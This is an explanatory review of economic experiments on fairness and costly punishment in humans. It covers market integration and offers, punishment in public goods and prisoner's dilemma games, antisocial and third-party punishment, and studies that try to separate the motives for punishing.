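In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) tested the market explanation again with the second project's three games. This time they measured market integration by the share of calories people bought, instead of by rankings. Offers were higher where people bought more of their food. Punishment was more common in larger communities, where people can't rely on everyone knowing everyone else's reputation. People who believed in a world religion also made fairer offers, a result highlighted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem in *God and Mammon Both Teach Fairness* (2010).

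Here fairness was associated with markets and punishment with community size, which suggests that societies can acquire the two separately. If a single disposition led people both to share and to punish, we would expect the same conditions to encourage both. These findings do not rule out a single disposition, however, because the 2006 results linked sharing and punishment across populations.

Hruschka and Henrich (2013) suggest in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* that people who often trade may learn norms for dealing fairly with strangers, and eventually follow them for their own sake. If this happens within a person's lifetime, those who trade more should make fairer offers than their neighbours.

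Within a society, people more involved in markets mostly don't make higher offers. In the first project, working for wages made no difference to offers in six societies, and wage workers clearly offered more only among the Orma. Machiguenga who planted more cash crops made somewhat higher offers, but among the Au, people who planted more land with food for their own use offered more. On Yasawa, Henrich and Henrich found no consistent effect of wages, trading or trips to market. In the game with an onlooker, villagers who went to market more often offered less, but this reflected a difference between the two villages.

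These tests are weak individually. The Yasawan analyses used about 30 people at a time, and few villagers differed much in how often they worked for wages or went to market. The share of food that people bought, the measure behind the 2010 result, varied so much from day to day that the researchers could use it only as a village average.

Sampling can also affect results in such small places. The last group of Yasawans to play the dictator and ultimatum games made lower offers than the rest. Many of them had declined earlier invitations, and the researchers thought them less involved in village life and less at ease with outsiders. In a larger community such people would probably never have played. Misunderstanding does not seem to have affected offers on Yasawa. Villagers who needed more examples before passing the test made much the same offers as those who learned quickly.

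The market explanation could still hold if norms are shared across whole communities. Someone who never goes to market may learn fairness from neighbours who do. If so, differences between neighbours would tell us little about whether markets affect fairness. Hruschka and Henrich note that social behaviour could take months, decades or centuries to respond to a changed environment, depending on how people acquire it.

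The Tsimane provide a test of this reply, because their villages lie at different distances along a river from San Borja, the only town where they can buy goods or find paid work. Michael Gurven ran the games in five of these villages. A proposer's village was the best predictor of what they offered, so local norms seem to exist. But Henrich and colleagues report that proposers in villages closer to town did not make higher offers. Five villages are too few to rule out a modest effect of distance, and norms may spread between villages whatever their distance from town. Even so, trade does not seem to explain the differences between these villages.

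Another difficulty with the idea that markets teach people to treat strangers fairly is that Machiguenga and Yasawan players knew their partner came from their own community. Their games therefore measured how people treat an anonymous neighbour, and people can learn to share with neighbours without a market, as the Aché and the whalers of Lamalera do.

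## Paying to punish free riders in group experiments

A responder who rejects a low offer punishes someone who has treated them badly directly. In a public goods game, a free rider takes advantage of the whole group, so each member could leave the punishing to the others. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would still pay to punish free riders.

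The 112 players were students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. In each round, the members of a group of four received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each member earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44, while the others earned 24 each.

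Each player played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had given and could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Every point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9 and ten points cost 30.

Some groups, the "partners", stayed together for all ten rounds. For the "strangers", the computer reshuffled 24 players into new groups before every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

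| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The same people played both with and without punishment. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of partners gave all their tokens, and in the last round without it, 53% of them gave nothing. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and fell in the first round after they removed it. Players evidently expected others to punish free riders before they had seen anyone do it.

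Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group. Among partners, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut that member's earnings for the round by about two thirds. Each token of shortfall added about 0.4 points among partners and 0.2 among strangers. People who gave more than the average also received a few points, but the number did not depend on how much more they gave.

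Players who gave fewer than 20 tokens and were punished usually gave more in the next round. Partners did so in 89% of cases and strangers in 78%. The average increase was about 4 tokens.

The percentage fines make it harder to tell why players punished free riders so heavily. A first punishment point cost the punisher 1 token. Against a free rider who had earned 44 tokens, it took away 4.4, a price of 0.23 for each token removed. Against a contributor who had earned 24, it took away only 2.4, a price of 0.42. As in the ultimatum game, the worse behaviour was also cheaper to punish. Fehr and Gächter avoided this in a second experiment, published in 2002, in which every token a punisher spent took 3 tokens from the target, whatever the target had earned. Many later experiments use the same rate.

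### Could punishing pay off later?

When a group stays the same from round to round, a member who punishes a free rider may get the money back. If the free rider gives 5 tokens more in each later round, the punisher gains 2 tokens each time. Members couldn't follow one person from round to round, because the computer listed the others' contributions in random order.

Strangers had much less to gain from punishing. Each player's next group included three of the 23 others in the session, so the chance of meeting a particular free rider again in the next round was 13%. If they did meet, a 4-token increase in the free rider's contribution would earn the punisher 1.6 tokens. That made the expected gain about 0.2 tokens, while the cheapest fine cost 1. An early fine could still pay for itself if the free rider contributed more in every later round. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions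 in which nobody met the same person twice. Players in those sessions contributed and punished about as much as the strangers.

The 2002 experiment used this stricter rule throughout. Contributions again rose over the six rounds with punishment and fell over the six without it. Punishers knew that if they made a free rider contribute more, only other people would benefit. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

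In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2008) removed the remaining strategic reason to punish by not telling players about fines until the end of the session, so a fine could not change how anyone behaved before then. Players still paid to punish, which Fudenberg and Pathak interpret as support for the view that people enjoy punishing. Players also kept cooperating, so the expectation of punishment seems to be enough to sustain contributions.

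### The strong reciprocity hypothesis

Fehr and Gächter had expected these results partly because many people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. They reasoned that many should therefore also be willing to pay to punish free riders. They also drew on evidence from other games that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to.

Strong reciprocity is the hypothesis that joins these two tendencies. *The nature of human altruism*, a 2003 review by Fehr and Fischbacher, defines it as a predisposition to reward others for cooperating and to punish them for violating norms, even when the person gains nothing. Fehr and Henrich stress that people behave this way even in anonymous one-shot encounters with unrelated strangers. Strong reciprocity differs from reciprocal altruism, which biologists had described earlier, because reciprocal altruists help or retaliate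 only when it benefits them in the long run.

Fehr and Fischbacher illustrate how people reward generosity with a game for two players who each have 10 units. The first player sends some units to the second, who then decides how many to send back. The experimenter doubles whatever either player sends. A selfish second player would return nothing, but in such experiments more than half of second players return something, and they return more when the first player sent more.

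They count rejections in the ultimatum game as "altruistic punishment". In their experiment, ten proposers each met a new responder in each of ten rounds. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offer by an average of 7% of the sum being divided, so a responder who gave up money by rejecting an offer helped the next one.

The word "altruistic" is misleading here because Fehr and Fischbacher define altruism by its effects, as a costly act that benefits others, rather than by its motive. A responder who rejects an offer purely out of spite is an altruist by this definition as long as the next responder gets more. The benefit is also small. If the sum is 10, the next responder gains about 0.7, while the rejection costs the first pair 10.

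Another of their experiments answers the objection that players in one-shot games behave as if they would meet again. Responders stated a minimum acceptable offer in each of ten games against different proposers. In some games the proposer could see the responder's past rejections, so a reputation for toughness was valuable. The average minimum was about 3 out of 10 when proposers couldn't see past rejections and more than 4 when they could. Of 94 responders, 82% set a higher minimum when they could build a reputation. Responders clearly noticed whether rejecting an offer could earn them more later, and they still demanded about 3 when it couldn't.

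Strong reciprocity would also explain why contributions collapse without punishment. In an example from Fehr and Fischbacher, members at first expect the others to give 80% of their tokens but are willing to give only 50% on average, partly because some members are selfish and give nothing. Members then expect 50% and give about 30%, and contributions keep falling. Without fines, a conditional cooperator can retaliate against a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. Fines let cooperators punish only the free rider. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a few selfish people can ruin cooperation when punishment is impossible, but when it is possible, a few punishers can sustain cooperation even if most of the group is selfish.

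This account fits the group averages well, but it doesn't require the same people to cooperate and punish. A group in which some members contribute and others punish would produce similar averages. To test whether one disposition explains both behaviors, experimenters have to measure both in the same individuals.

### How much punishment people buy at different prices

If people want to punish, they should do it less when it costs more, as with most things they buy. Economists call this the law of demand. It is hard to test in the ultimatum game, because lower offers are both less fair and cheaper to reject. Experimenters have therefore used public goods games, where they can vary the price of punishing the same offence.

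Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand*, varied the price of punishment at random, so it did not depend on how badly the target had behaved. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, report that players in that experiment and in Carpenter's bought less punishment when the price was higher, and they found the same in their own experiment.

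Nikiforakis and Normann wanted to know how the price of punishing affects cooperation. They had 120 players in and around London play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, again with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each token a punisher spent took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, depending on the group. A fifth set of groups could not punish. The table also shows the ultimatum offer that would cost the responder the same to reject, per token the proposer loses.

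| Tokens taken for each token spent | Price of punishment | Ultimatum offer with the same price | Contributions over the ten rounds | Total earnings compared with groups that could not punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | Fell | Never caught up |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% | Stayed about level | Caught up in the last two rounds |
| 3 | 0.33 | 25% | Rose | Ahead from round seven |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% | Rose | Ahead from round four |

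In the last two rounds, 75% of players contributed everything when each token spent on punishment took 4 from the target, compared with 2% when punishment was impossible. These contributions don't directly measure demand for punishment. When each token does more damage, the price of punishment falls, but free riders have more to fear even if punishers spend no more. Stronger fines also leave fewer free riders to punish. A fair test of demand therefore has to compare how much people punish the same shortfall in contributions at different prices.

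In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl recruited participants from outside the usual student population and varied how much punishment cost the punisher and how much it took from the target. Cooperation broke down when punishing was relatively expensive or took little from the target. The cooperation Fehr and Gächter observed therefore depended partly on letting players take a lot from a free rider at little cost to themselves.

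Each token spent on punishment usually takes 3 from the punished player. Rejecting an offer of 25% has the same price, since a responder who rejects 5 out of 20 gives up 5 to take 15 from the proposer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model for two players, the same people would pay this price to punish and reject any offer below a quarter, because both require an α (dislike of being behind) above 0.5. But a player in a public goods game can spend a single token, while a responder can only reject the whole offer. Somebody who is mildly annoyed might therefore punish a free rider and still accept 25%.

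The groups in which each token spent on punishment took only 1 from the target are a useful test of inequity aversion. Punishing a free rider at this rate doesn't narrow the gap between them and the punisher, and it leaves the punisher behind the other two members. Someone who only disliked unequal payoffs would never do it. But some players must have punished, because these groups already earned significantly less in the first round than groups that couldn't punish, although they had contributed similar amounts. A wish to hurt free riders explains this better than inequity aversion does.

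If people punish free riders more when it costs them less, price probably also partly explains why responders reject lower offers more often, since they give up less money by doing so. It can't explain all of it, because onlookers in the cross-cultural experiments also punished lower offers more often, even though the price of punishing was constant.

### Punishing people who contribute

The partner and stranger experiments in Zurich suggested that people mostly punish free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target.

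In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 punishing someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less. How heavily players punished free riders varied little between cities. But some players also punished people who had given as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

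The table gives average contributions in eight of the cities, starting with those where antisocial punishment was lowest.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% of their tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Without punishment, the differences between cities were about half as large, and players in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston. Punishment did not significantly change contributions in five of the 16 cities. Earlier experiments with similar rules, almost all of them in the United States and Western Europe, had always found an increase.

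Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Antisocial punishment may not have caused the whole difference, because cities where it later became common already had lower contributions in the first round with punishment, before anyone was fined. Players may have expected such punishment, or people who give little may be more inclined to punish those who give more.

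Herrmann and colleagues therefore also compared groups that had started at the same level. When a group's average antisocial punishment was one point higher, its members gave 2.2 tokens less in the remaining rounds, or 1.3 less when compared only with groups in the same city. An extra point of punishment for free riders went with an increase of only about half a token. So antisocial punishment probably discourages contributions, and it seems to lower them more than the same amount of punishment for free riders raises them.

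Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had been fined in one round did more of it in the next, a pattern that was clear in seven cities and weaker in most others. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. In Zurich, some of Fehr and Gächter's players had given revenge as their reason in a questionnaire, and others had said they wanted to earn more than the rest of their group.

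At the usual rate, a player who spends 1 token on punishment gains 2 relative to the target, so punishment appeals to anyone who wants to come out ahead, whatever the target has contributed. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players distrust people who seem too generous, as the Au and Gnau of New Guinea may have done when they rejected offers above half. Others may resent people whose contributions make them look bad. Some antisocial punishment may be meant to help the group. For example, a player who gave 5 tokens might punish another who also gave 5 to get them both to contribute more.

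Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. With 16 groups of students, the experiment can't show which of these matters or whether either is a cause. It does show that a willingness to pay for punishment isn't enough to enforce cooperation. Strong reciprocity describes punishers who uphold a norm, but many of the players in Muscat and Athens punished people who had cooperated.

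How people interpret a fine may also affect how they react to it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that players in some cities felt less ashamed when others punished them. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, a recent experiment with 950 participants, found that punishment by onlookers worked less well when people knew the onlookers received a bonus for punishing.

### Do groups gain once they have paid for the punishment?

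Punishment raises a group's total earnings only if the gain from higher contributions exceeds the tokens lost to punishing. When each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of four members, the group gets back 1.6 tokens, a net gain of 0.6. A punisher who spends 1 token to take 3 from another member reduces the group's total by 4. Members must then contribute almost 7 extra tokens, in that round or later, to make up for that loss.

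In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment raised the average contribution among strangers from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens, which was worth 4.7 tokens per person in each round before the cost of fines. The fines cost more than that in most rounds, and strangers earned more with punishment than without it only in the last two. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on. By the last round, groups with punishment earned about 10% more than groups without it among strangers, and about 20% more among partners.

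Most experiments of about ten rounds have found that punishment raises contributions but doesn't significantly raise earnings. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that these games were too short. In 2008 they had 207 people play for either ten or fifty rounds in fixed groups of three (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Each token put in the common pot returned 0.5 tokens to every member, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the person punished.

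| | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of punishment on average contribution | +3.6 tokens | +9.6 tokens |
| Value of those contributions to each member | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Effect on average earnings per round | −4.7 | About +3 |
| Implied cost of punishment per member and round | 6.5 | About 1.8 |

The second and fourth rows can be calculated from the other two, since each token contributed adds half a token to a group's total. Contributions rose more in the long game, but the cost of punishment differed more, falling by more than two thirds. Once free riders had learned that the others would punish them, the threat alone was mostly enough to make them contribute. Reason, an American magazine, quotes Gächter and colleagues' conclusion that in the long run the costs of punishment "become negligible".

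In the first ten rounds, players who knew they had fifty rounds ahead of them also gave more and punished less than people in the ten-round game. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round. According to Yong, some players tried to get away with free riding, and others punished because nobody could respond any more.

The loss in the ten-round game is hard to reconcile with Nikiforakis and Normann's result, in which groups with the same price of punishment were ahead by the seventh round. The two experiments differed in group size and in the return on contributions, and Nikiforakis and Normann had only six groups for each price. Whether a short game ends in a gain or a loss can therefore depend on details that have little to do with people's willingness to punish.

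The long-run gain also depends on rules that protect punishers. In these experiments, players usually don't learn who punished them and can't respond directly. Nikiforakis and Normann cite an earlier experiment by Nikiforakis in which players could punish their punishers in an extra stage. Cooperation fell, and groups ended up with less than if punishment had been impossible. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that recent evolutionary models also predict smaller gains, even in the long run, when people can choose from a wider range of punishments.

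Players in the standard game also know exactly what everyone contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared long games with accurate and inaccurate information about contributions. With accurate information, more severe punishment meant higher contributions and earnings. With inaccurate information, groups that could use ordinary punishment earned significantly less than groups that couldn't punish, even in the long run. Very severe punishment raised contributions enough to offset its cost, but groups still earned only about as much as those that couldn't punish. Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess who has done their share, so the fifty-round result may overstate the benefits of punishment.

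Groups may also have cheaper ways to encourage contributions. Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, ran cooperation games in a foraging society where reputation matters greatly. Participants cooperated more when they could punish one another, when their social image was at stake, and when both applied. But average earnings rose significantly only when social image alone was at stake, because disapproval, unlike a fine, costs the group no money.

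## Punishment added to the prisoner's dilemma

In a public goods game, several members may punish the same free rider, and the whole group gains if the free rider starts contributing. The effect of a single fine is easier to see in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, because only the cheated player can impose the fine or gain from it later.

Suppose two people play the dilemma described earlier. Mutual cooperation earns them 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each then sees the other's move and can pay 1 to fine the other 3. A lone defector who is fined ends up with 2 instead of 5, and would have earned 3 by cooperating. Even if the fine is uncertain, it can make defecting worse than cooperating. If a cooperating partner fines defectors with probability q, defecting earns 5 − 3q on average, which is less than 3 if q is above two thirds.

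The difficulty is that the cheated player has to pay to punish after the harm is done. That player already has 0, and imposing the fine lowers this to −1. A responder offered a quarter of the sum in the ultimatum game faces the same kind of choice, and rejecting the offer costs the same amount.

The fine also makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. If both players plan to cooperate and to fine a defector, either would earn 2 instead of 3 by defecting. But the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, since a cheated player who cares only about money would not spend 1 to fine the defector. The dilemma with fines resembles the ultimatum game, where selfish players could also settle on an equal split only if the proposer believed the responder's empty threat to reject anything less. In both games, the threat would be credible if the player making it could commit to carrying it out.

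People seem to believe such threats. Bayer (2019), in *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games*, found that punishment is credible because of motives such as negative reciprocity, and that making the threat subgame perfect did not make it more credible.

### Cooperate, defect or punish

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) added punishment as a third move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 104 participants, from colleges around Boston, played in anonymous pairs. After each round the game had a 75% chance of continuing, so a pair played four rounds on average before everyone changed partners.

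In each round, both players moved at the same time. A cooperator paid 1 to give the partner 2 in one version of the game and 3 in the other. A defector took 1 from the partner, and a punisher paid 1 to make the partner lose 4. Control groups could only cooperate or defect.

Each cooperative move therefore added 1 or 2 to a pair's total earnings, depending on the version. Defection moved money from one player to the other without changing the total, and each punishment reduced the total by 5. The average earnings in the table follow from these amounts and from how often players chose each move.

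| | Partner receives 2 | Partner receives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves, control groups | 21.2% | 43.0% |
| Cooperative moves, groups with punishment | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Punishing moves | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average earnings per round, control groups | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Average earnings per round, groups with punishment | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Dreber and colleagues found that players cooperated more when punishment was possible, but found no significant difference in earnings. A few punishments were enough to cancel the gains from a lot of cooperation.

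Individuals who punished more earned less. In the version where cooperation gave the partner 2, none of the five highest earners ever punished. Each extra punishment was associated with average earnings per round that were 0.042 lower in that version and 0.029 lower in the other. Participants played about 79 rounds each, so the total loss was about 3.3 and 2.3 units per punishment. Punishing always earned a player 2 less in the same round than defecting would have, so most of the loss was the direct cost of punishing, and punishers didn't earn it back later.

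Punishers might have earned less because they met more defectors. To check, Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did immediately after a partner defected. Those who often responded by punishing earned less than those who responded by defecting, much as in tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some defectors may be more stubborn than others.

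In theory, punishment could have benefited the punisher in this game. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, assumes that defectors respond to a fine by cooperating until they have given up as much as the fine took from them. In the version where cooperation gives the partner 3, a defector who switches to cooperation gives up 2 per round and makes the partner 4 better off. A fine of 4 should then produce two rounds of cooperation, worth 8 to the punisher. But defectors in the experiment seldom responded like this, and some punished in return. One pair punished each other repeatedly and ended six rounds at −20 and −14.

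### Was the design to blame?

To punish, a player in this experiment had to give up the chance to cooperate or defect in that round. Dreber and colleagues counted this opportunity cost as an advantage of their design. But it also meant that, unlike members of a public goods group, players could not both cooperate and punish in the same round.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, removed this restriction. Their 120 participants in London played 50 rounds with the same partner, and decided whether to punish in a separate step, after seeing each other's moves. Each unit spent on punishment took 4 from the partner if the punisher was a "strong" player, but only 1 if "weak". Players could also sit out a round, so a strong player could not force a weak one to accept exploitation.

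Players cooperated more with partners who could punish them severely. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one, while strong players cooperated in 84% and 78%. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner had cooperated, and punishing them brought no additional benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. The possibility of a heavy fine therefore seems to encourage cooperation, even if imposing one doesn't help the punisher.

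Another objection is that Dreber's games were too short. Yong answers Dreber's result with the fifty-round public goods experiment by Gächter and colleagues, in which groups eventually gained from punishment. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that its players could punish only once per round, and did so anonymously. In a two-player game, the target always knows who imposed the fine and can retaliate. Bone's players did not benefit from punishing even over 50 rounds. In a 2017 experiment by Xuelong Li and colleagues, described in Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?*, players also kept the same opponents for 50 rounds, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation. How easily people can retaliate may therefore matter more than how long they play.

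A commentary on the website Cognition and Culture, *Experimental demonstration of cultural attitudes to punishment?*, objects that the experiment tested the wrong kind of punishment. The theory that punishment evolved for the good of the group concerns people who have nothing to gain from punishing. Someone who punishes a partner they will meet again may just be warning the partner not to exploit them. On this view, the experiment shows that such warnings often fail, but provides little evidence about people who punish strangers.

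The same commentary discusses a repeat of the experiment with students in Beijing, where punishment left cooperation unchanged or reduced it. More than a quarter of these students punished their partner in the first round, before the partner had done anything, compared with under 5% in Boston. The researchers attributed the difference to culture, but the commentary suggests that the Beijing students may instead have understood the game as a contest. Either way, punishment does not reliably produce the increase in cooperation seen in Boston.

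Dreber and her colleagues concluded that people probably evolved to punish for other reasons, such as establishing dominance. In Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), Dreber suggests that punishment may be a way to get others to do what one wants. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it shows that punishing was unprofitable in one game but doesn't show what punishment was once useful for.

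### Fines from onlookers

A player who punishes a regular partner may be angry or may hope for better treatment, and the punishment looks the same either way. Fehr and Fischbacher separated these motives in experiments on third-party punishment, published in 2004, in which onlookers who had lost nothing could pay to punish a player. The players were students in Zurich who interacted anonymously, and the onlookers could not profit from punishing.

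In the first experiment, a dictator with 100 points could give up to 50 to a recipient who had none. An onlooker with 50 points could then take 3 points from the dictator for each point spent. About 60% of the 22 onlookers punished dictators who gave less than half. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 left after an equal split.

In the second experiment, two players with 10 points each played a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep the points or send them to the other, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. If both cooperated by sending their points, each earned 30. If both defected by keeping them, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player 10 more than cooperating, whatever the other player did.

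Of 24 onlookers, 46% punished a player who defected against a cooperator, and 21% punished a defector whose partner had also defected. Only 4% to 8% punished cooperators. Counting the onlookers who did nothing, a lone defector lost an average of 10 points, which equaled the gain from defecting. When both players defected, each lost less than 2 points. Onlookers evidently thought it much worse to defect against a cooperator than against another defector.

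A further experiment with 94 students compared this with second-party punishment. Players could punish either their own partner or a player from another pair.

| Who could punish the defector | Share who punished | Average points spent | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector's own partner | 67% | 8.4 | 25 |
| An onlooker, if the defector's partner had cooperated | 59% | 3.1 | 9 |
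| An onlooker, if the defector's partner had also defected | 33% | 1.4 | 4 |

When a player defected against a cooperator, onlookers punished the defector almost as often as the cheated partner did, but they spent much less. Punishment by the partner made defection unprofitable, but punishment by a single onlooker was not quite enough to do so. Recipients also punished more heavily than onlookers in the dictator game. For every 10 points by which a gift fell short of half, recipients took 14 points from the dictator and onlookers took 6.

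Several theories that economists proposed for rejections in the ultimatum game don't fully explain these results. In Rabin's theory, people punish those who have been unkind to them, but the defector had done nothing to the onlooker. In Bolton and Ockenfels's theory, people care about their share of the total, but the onlooker in the dictator game had exactly a third. Fehr and Schmidt's model does better, because the onlooker had less than a selfish dictator or a lone defector. But it can't explain why some onlookers punished after mutual defection, when the onlooker had 40 points and the defectors had 25 each, counting the extra points that everyone received for the second stage.

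Some onlookers apparently punish because they think defection is wrong. Research with children suggests that people learn such norms early. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study in which children aged 4 to 14 in six countries could punish somebody for a selfish or a generous choice. By about age 9 or 10, children in four of the six societies punished selfish choices more often. In these societies, a video of an adult approving of punishment for selfishness also influenced children more than a video of an adult approving of punishment for generosity.

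### Punishing when the gap can't shrink

A player may punish a defector to reduce the defector's lead or simply to hurt the defector. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, separated these aims with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for three players. Each earned 36 tokens if all cooperated and 20 if all defected. A player earned 8 more by defecting, whatever the other two did. The players stated in advance how much they would punish each of the others for every combination of moves.

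For 120 players, each token spent on punishment took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. For another 93, each token spent took 1 token from the target, so punishing did not change the gap between punisher and target. The table shows how many players punished in each group.

| | Cheap punishment | One token for one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
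| Cooperators who punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors who punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Cooperators continued to punish defectors even when they could no longer catch up with them in earnings. Those who punished took away about 8 tokens from defectors in both groups, although this cost them roughly two and a half times as much at the higher price. Inequity aversion can't explain this. Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was retaliation, a wish to harm people who had behaved unfairly.

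When punishment was cheap, a third of defectors punished cooperators, who had just made them richer. Almost none did so at the higher price, when punishing could not put them further ahead. Falk and colleagues therefore attribute the defectors' punishment to a spiteful wish to increase their lead. The higher price could also have discouraged them, since the experiment changed the price and the effect on the gap together. But cooperators paid the higher price and did no less harm to defectors, so the defectors' motive for punishing must at least have been much weaker than the cooperators'.

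The strategy method may have exaggerated the spite. When 102 other players responded to real moves and punishment was cheap, 17% of defectors punished cooperators, though the group included only 23 defectors. About 70% of cooperators punished defectors, much as before, but they took nearly twice as much from them. People seem to punish an actual defection more severely than one they only imagine.

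### Six games to separate motives

Retaliation was the leading motive in Zurich, but a more recent and much larger experiment points to inequality. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people, in samples chosen to represent Britain and the United States, play six one-shot games online. In each game, another person either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants said in advance, for each case, whether they would pay 10 pence to punish that person. Punishment took 30 pence from the target in five of the games.

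In four games, the thief took the money from the participant but ended up no richer than them. In one of these, a computer decided whether the theft happened, and in another, participants could spend 10 pence to take only 10 from the thief. In the fifth game, the theft left the thief with 70 pence and the participant with 50. In the sixth, the thief stole from a third person while the participant, who had more than either of them, watched.

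Each possible motive would lead to a different pattern of choices. People who want to deter thieves should punish every deliberate theft from themselves, but not a theft chosen by a computer. People who only mind having less than the other player should punish only the thief who overtook them. The table shows how many participants fitted each pattern exactly.

| Motive | Thefts punished | Participants |
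|---|---|---|
| Never punish | None | 873 (43%) |
| Make everyone's payoffs more equal | Those that left the thief ahead of the victim | 136 (7%) |
| Avoid being behind | Only the one that left the participant behind | 129 (6%) |
| Enforce a norm against harm | All deliberate thefts | 24 (1%) |
| Deter the thief | All deliberate thefts from the participant | 15 (1%) |
| Take revenge | All thefts from the participant, even a computer's | 11 (1%) |
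| Get ahead or improve one's position | Various, including some who did not steal | 6 (under 1%) |
| No exact match | Mixed | 816 (41%) |

Of the 321 people who punished and fitted a pattern exactly, 265 (83%) fitted one of the two patterns based on inequality. Nobody punished only those who did not steal. But 816 people fitted no pattern exactly, so the table leaves out most of the people who punished.

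Claessens and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that allowed for occasional mistakes. Not punishing was still the most common strategy, followed by equalising payoffs. Some people had punished only the theft from the third person, a pattern the researchers had not planned for. When they added it to the model, the evidence for equalising payoffs weakened.

The design also makes it hard to distinguish a dislike of inequality from a dislike of theft. Targets were richer than their victims only when they had deliberately stolen, so no game tested whether people would punish someone who was ahead for an innocent reason. Some people may want to punish theft but think it worth 10 pence only when the thief comes out ahead, and they would fit one of the inequality patterns. These patterns are also easier to match by chance, because they involve only one or two punishments, while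 the deterrence pattern requires four.

The experiment was also less likely to find that people punish to deter, because participants would never meet the thief again. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people in other experiments also punish when they can't influence anyone's behaviour. Another limitation is that 38% of participants did not believe their choices affected real people's money.

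The results from Zurich and from Britain and the United States may be compatible. Falk's cooperators punished defectors who had got ahead of them, even when this could not reduce the gap. In the newer study, most of the punishers who fitted a pattern punished a thief only if the thief ended up ahead of the victim. People may therefore punish because someone has gained an unfair advantage, without necessarily wanting to restore equality. Falk and Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity likewise treats an unequal outcome as a reason to retaliate. A good test would be a game in which the thief gets ahead and each unit spent on punishment takes only one from the thief, a combination that Claessens and colleagues did not include.

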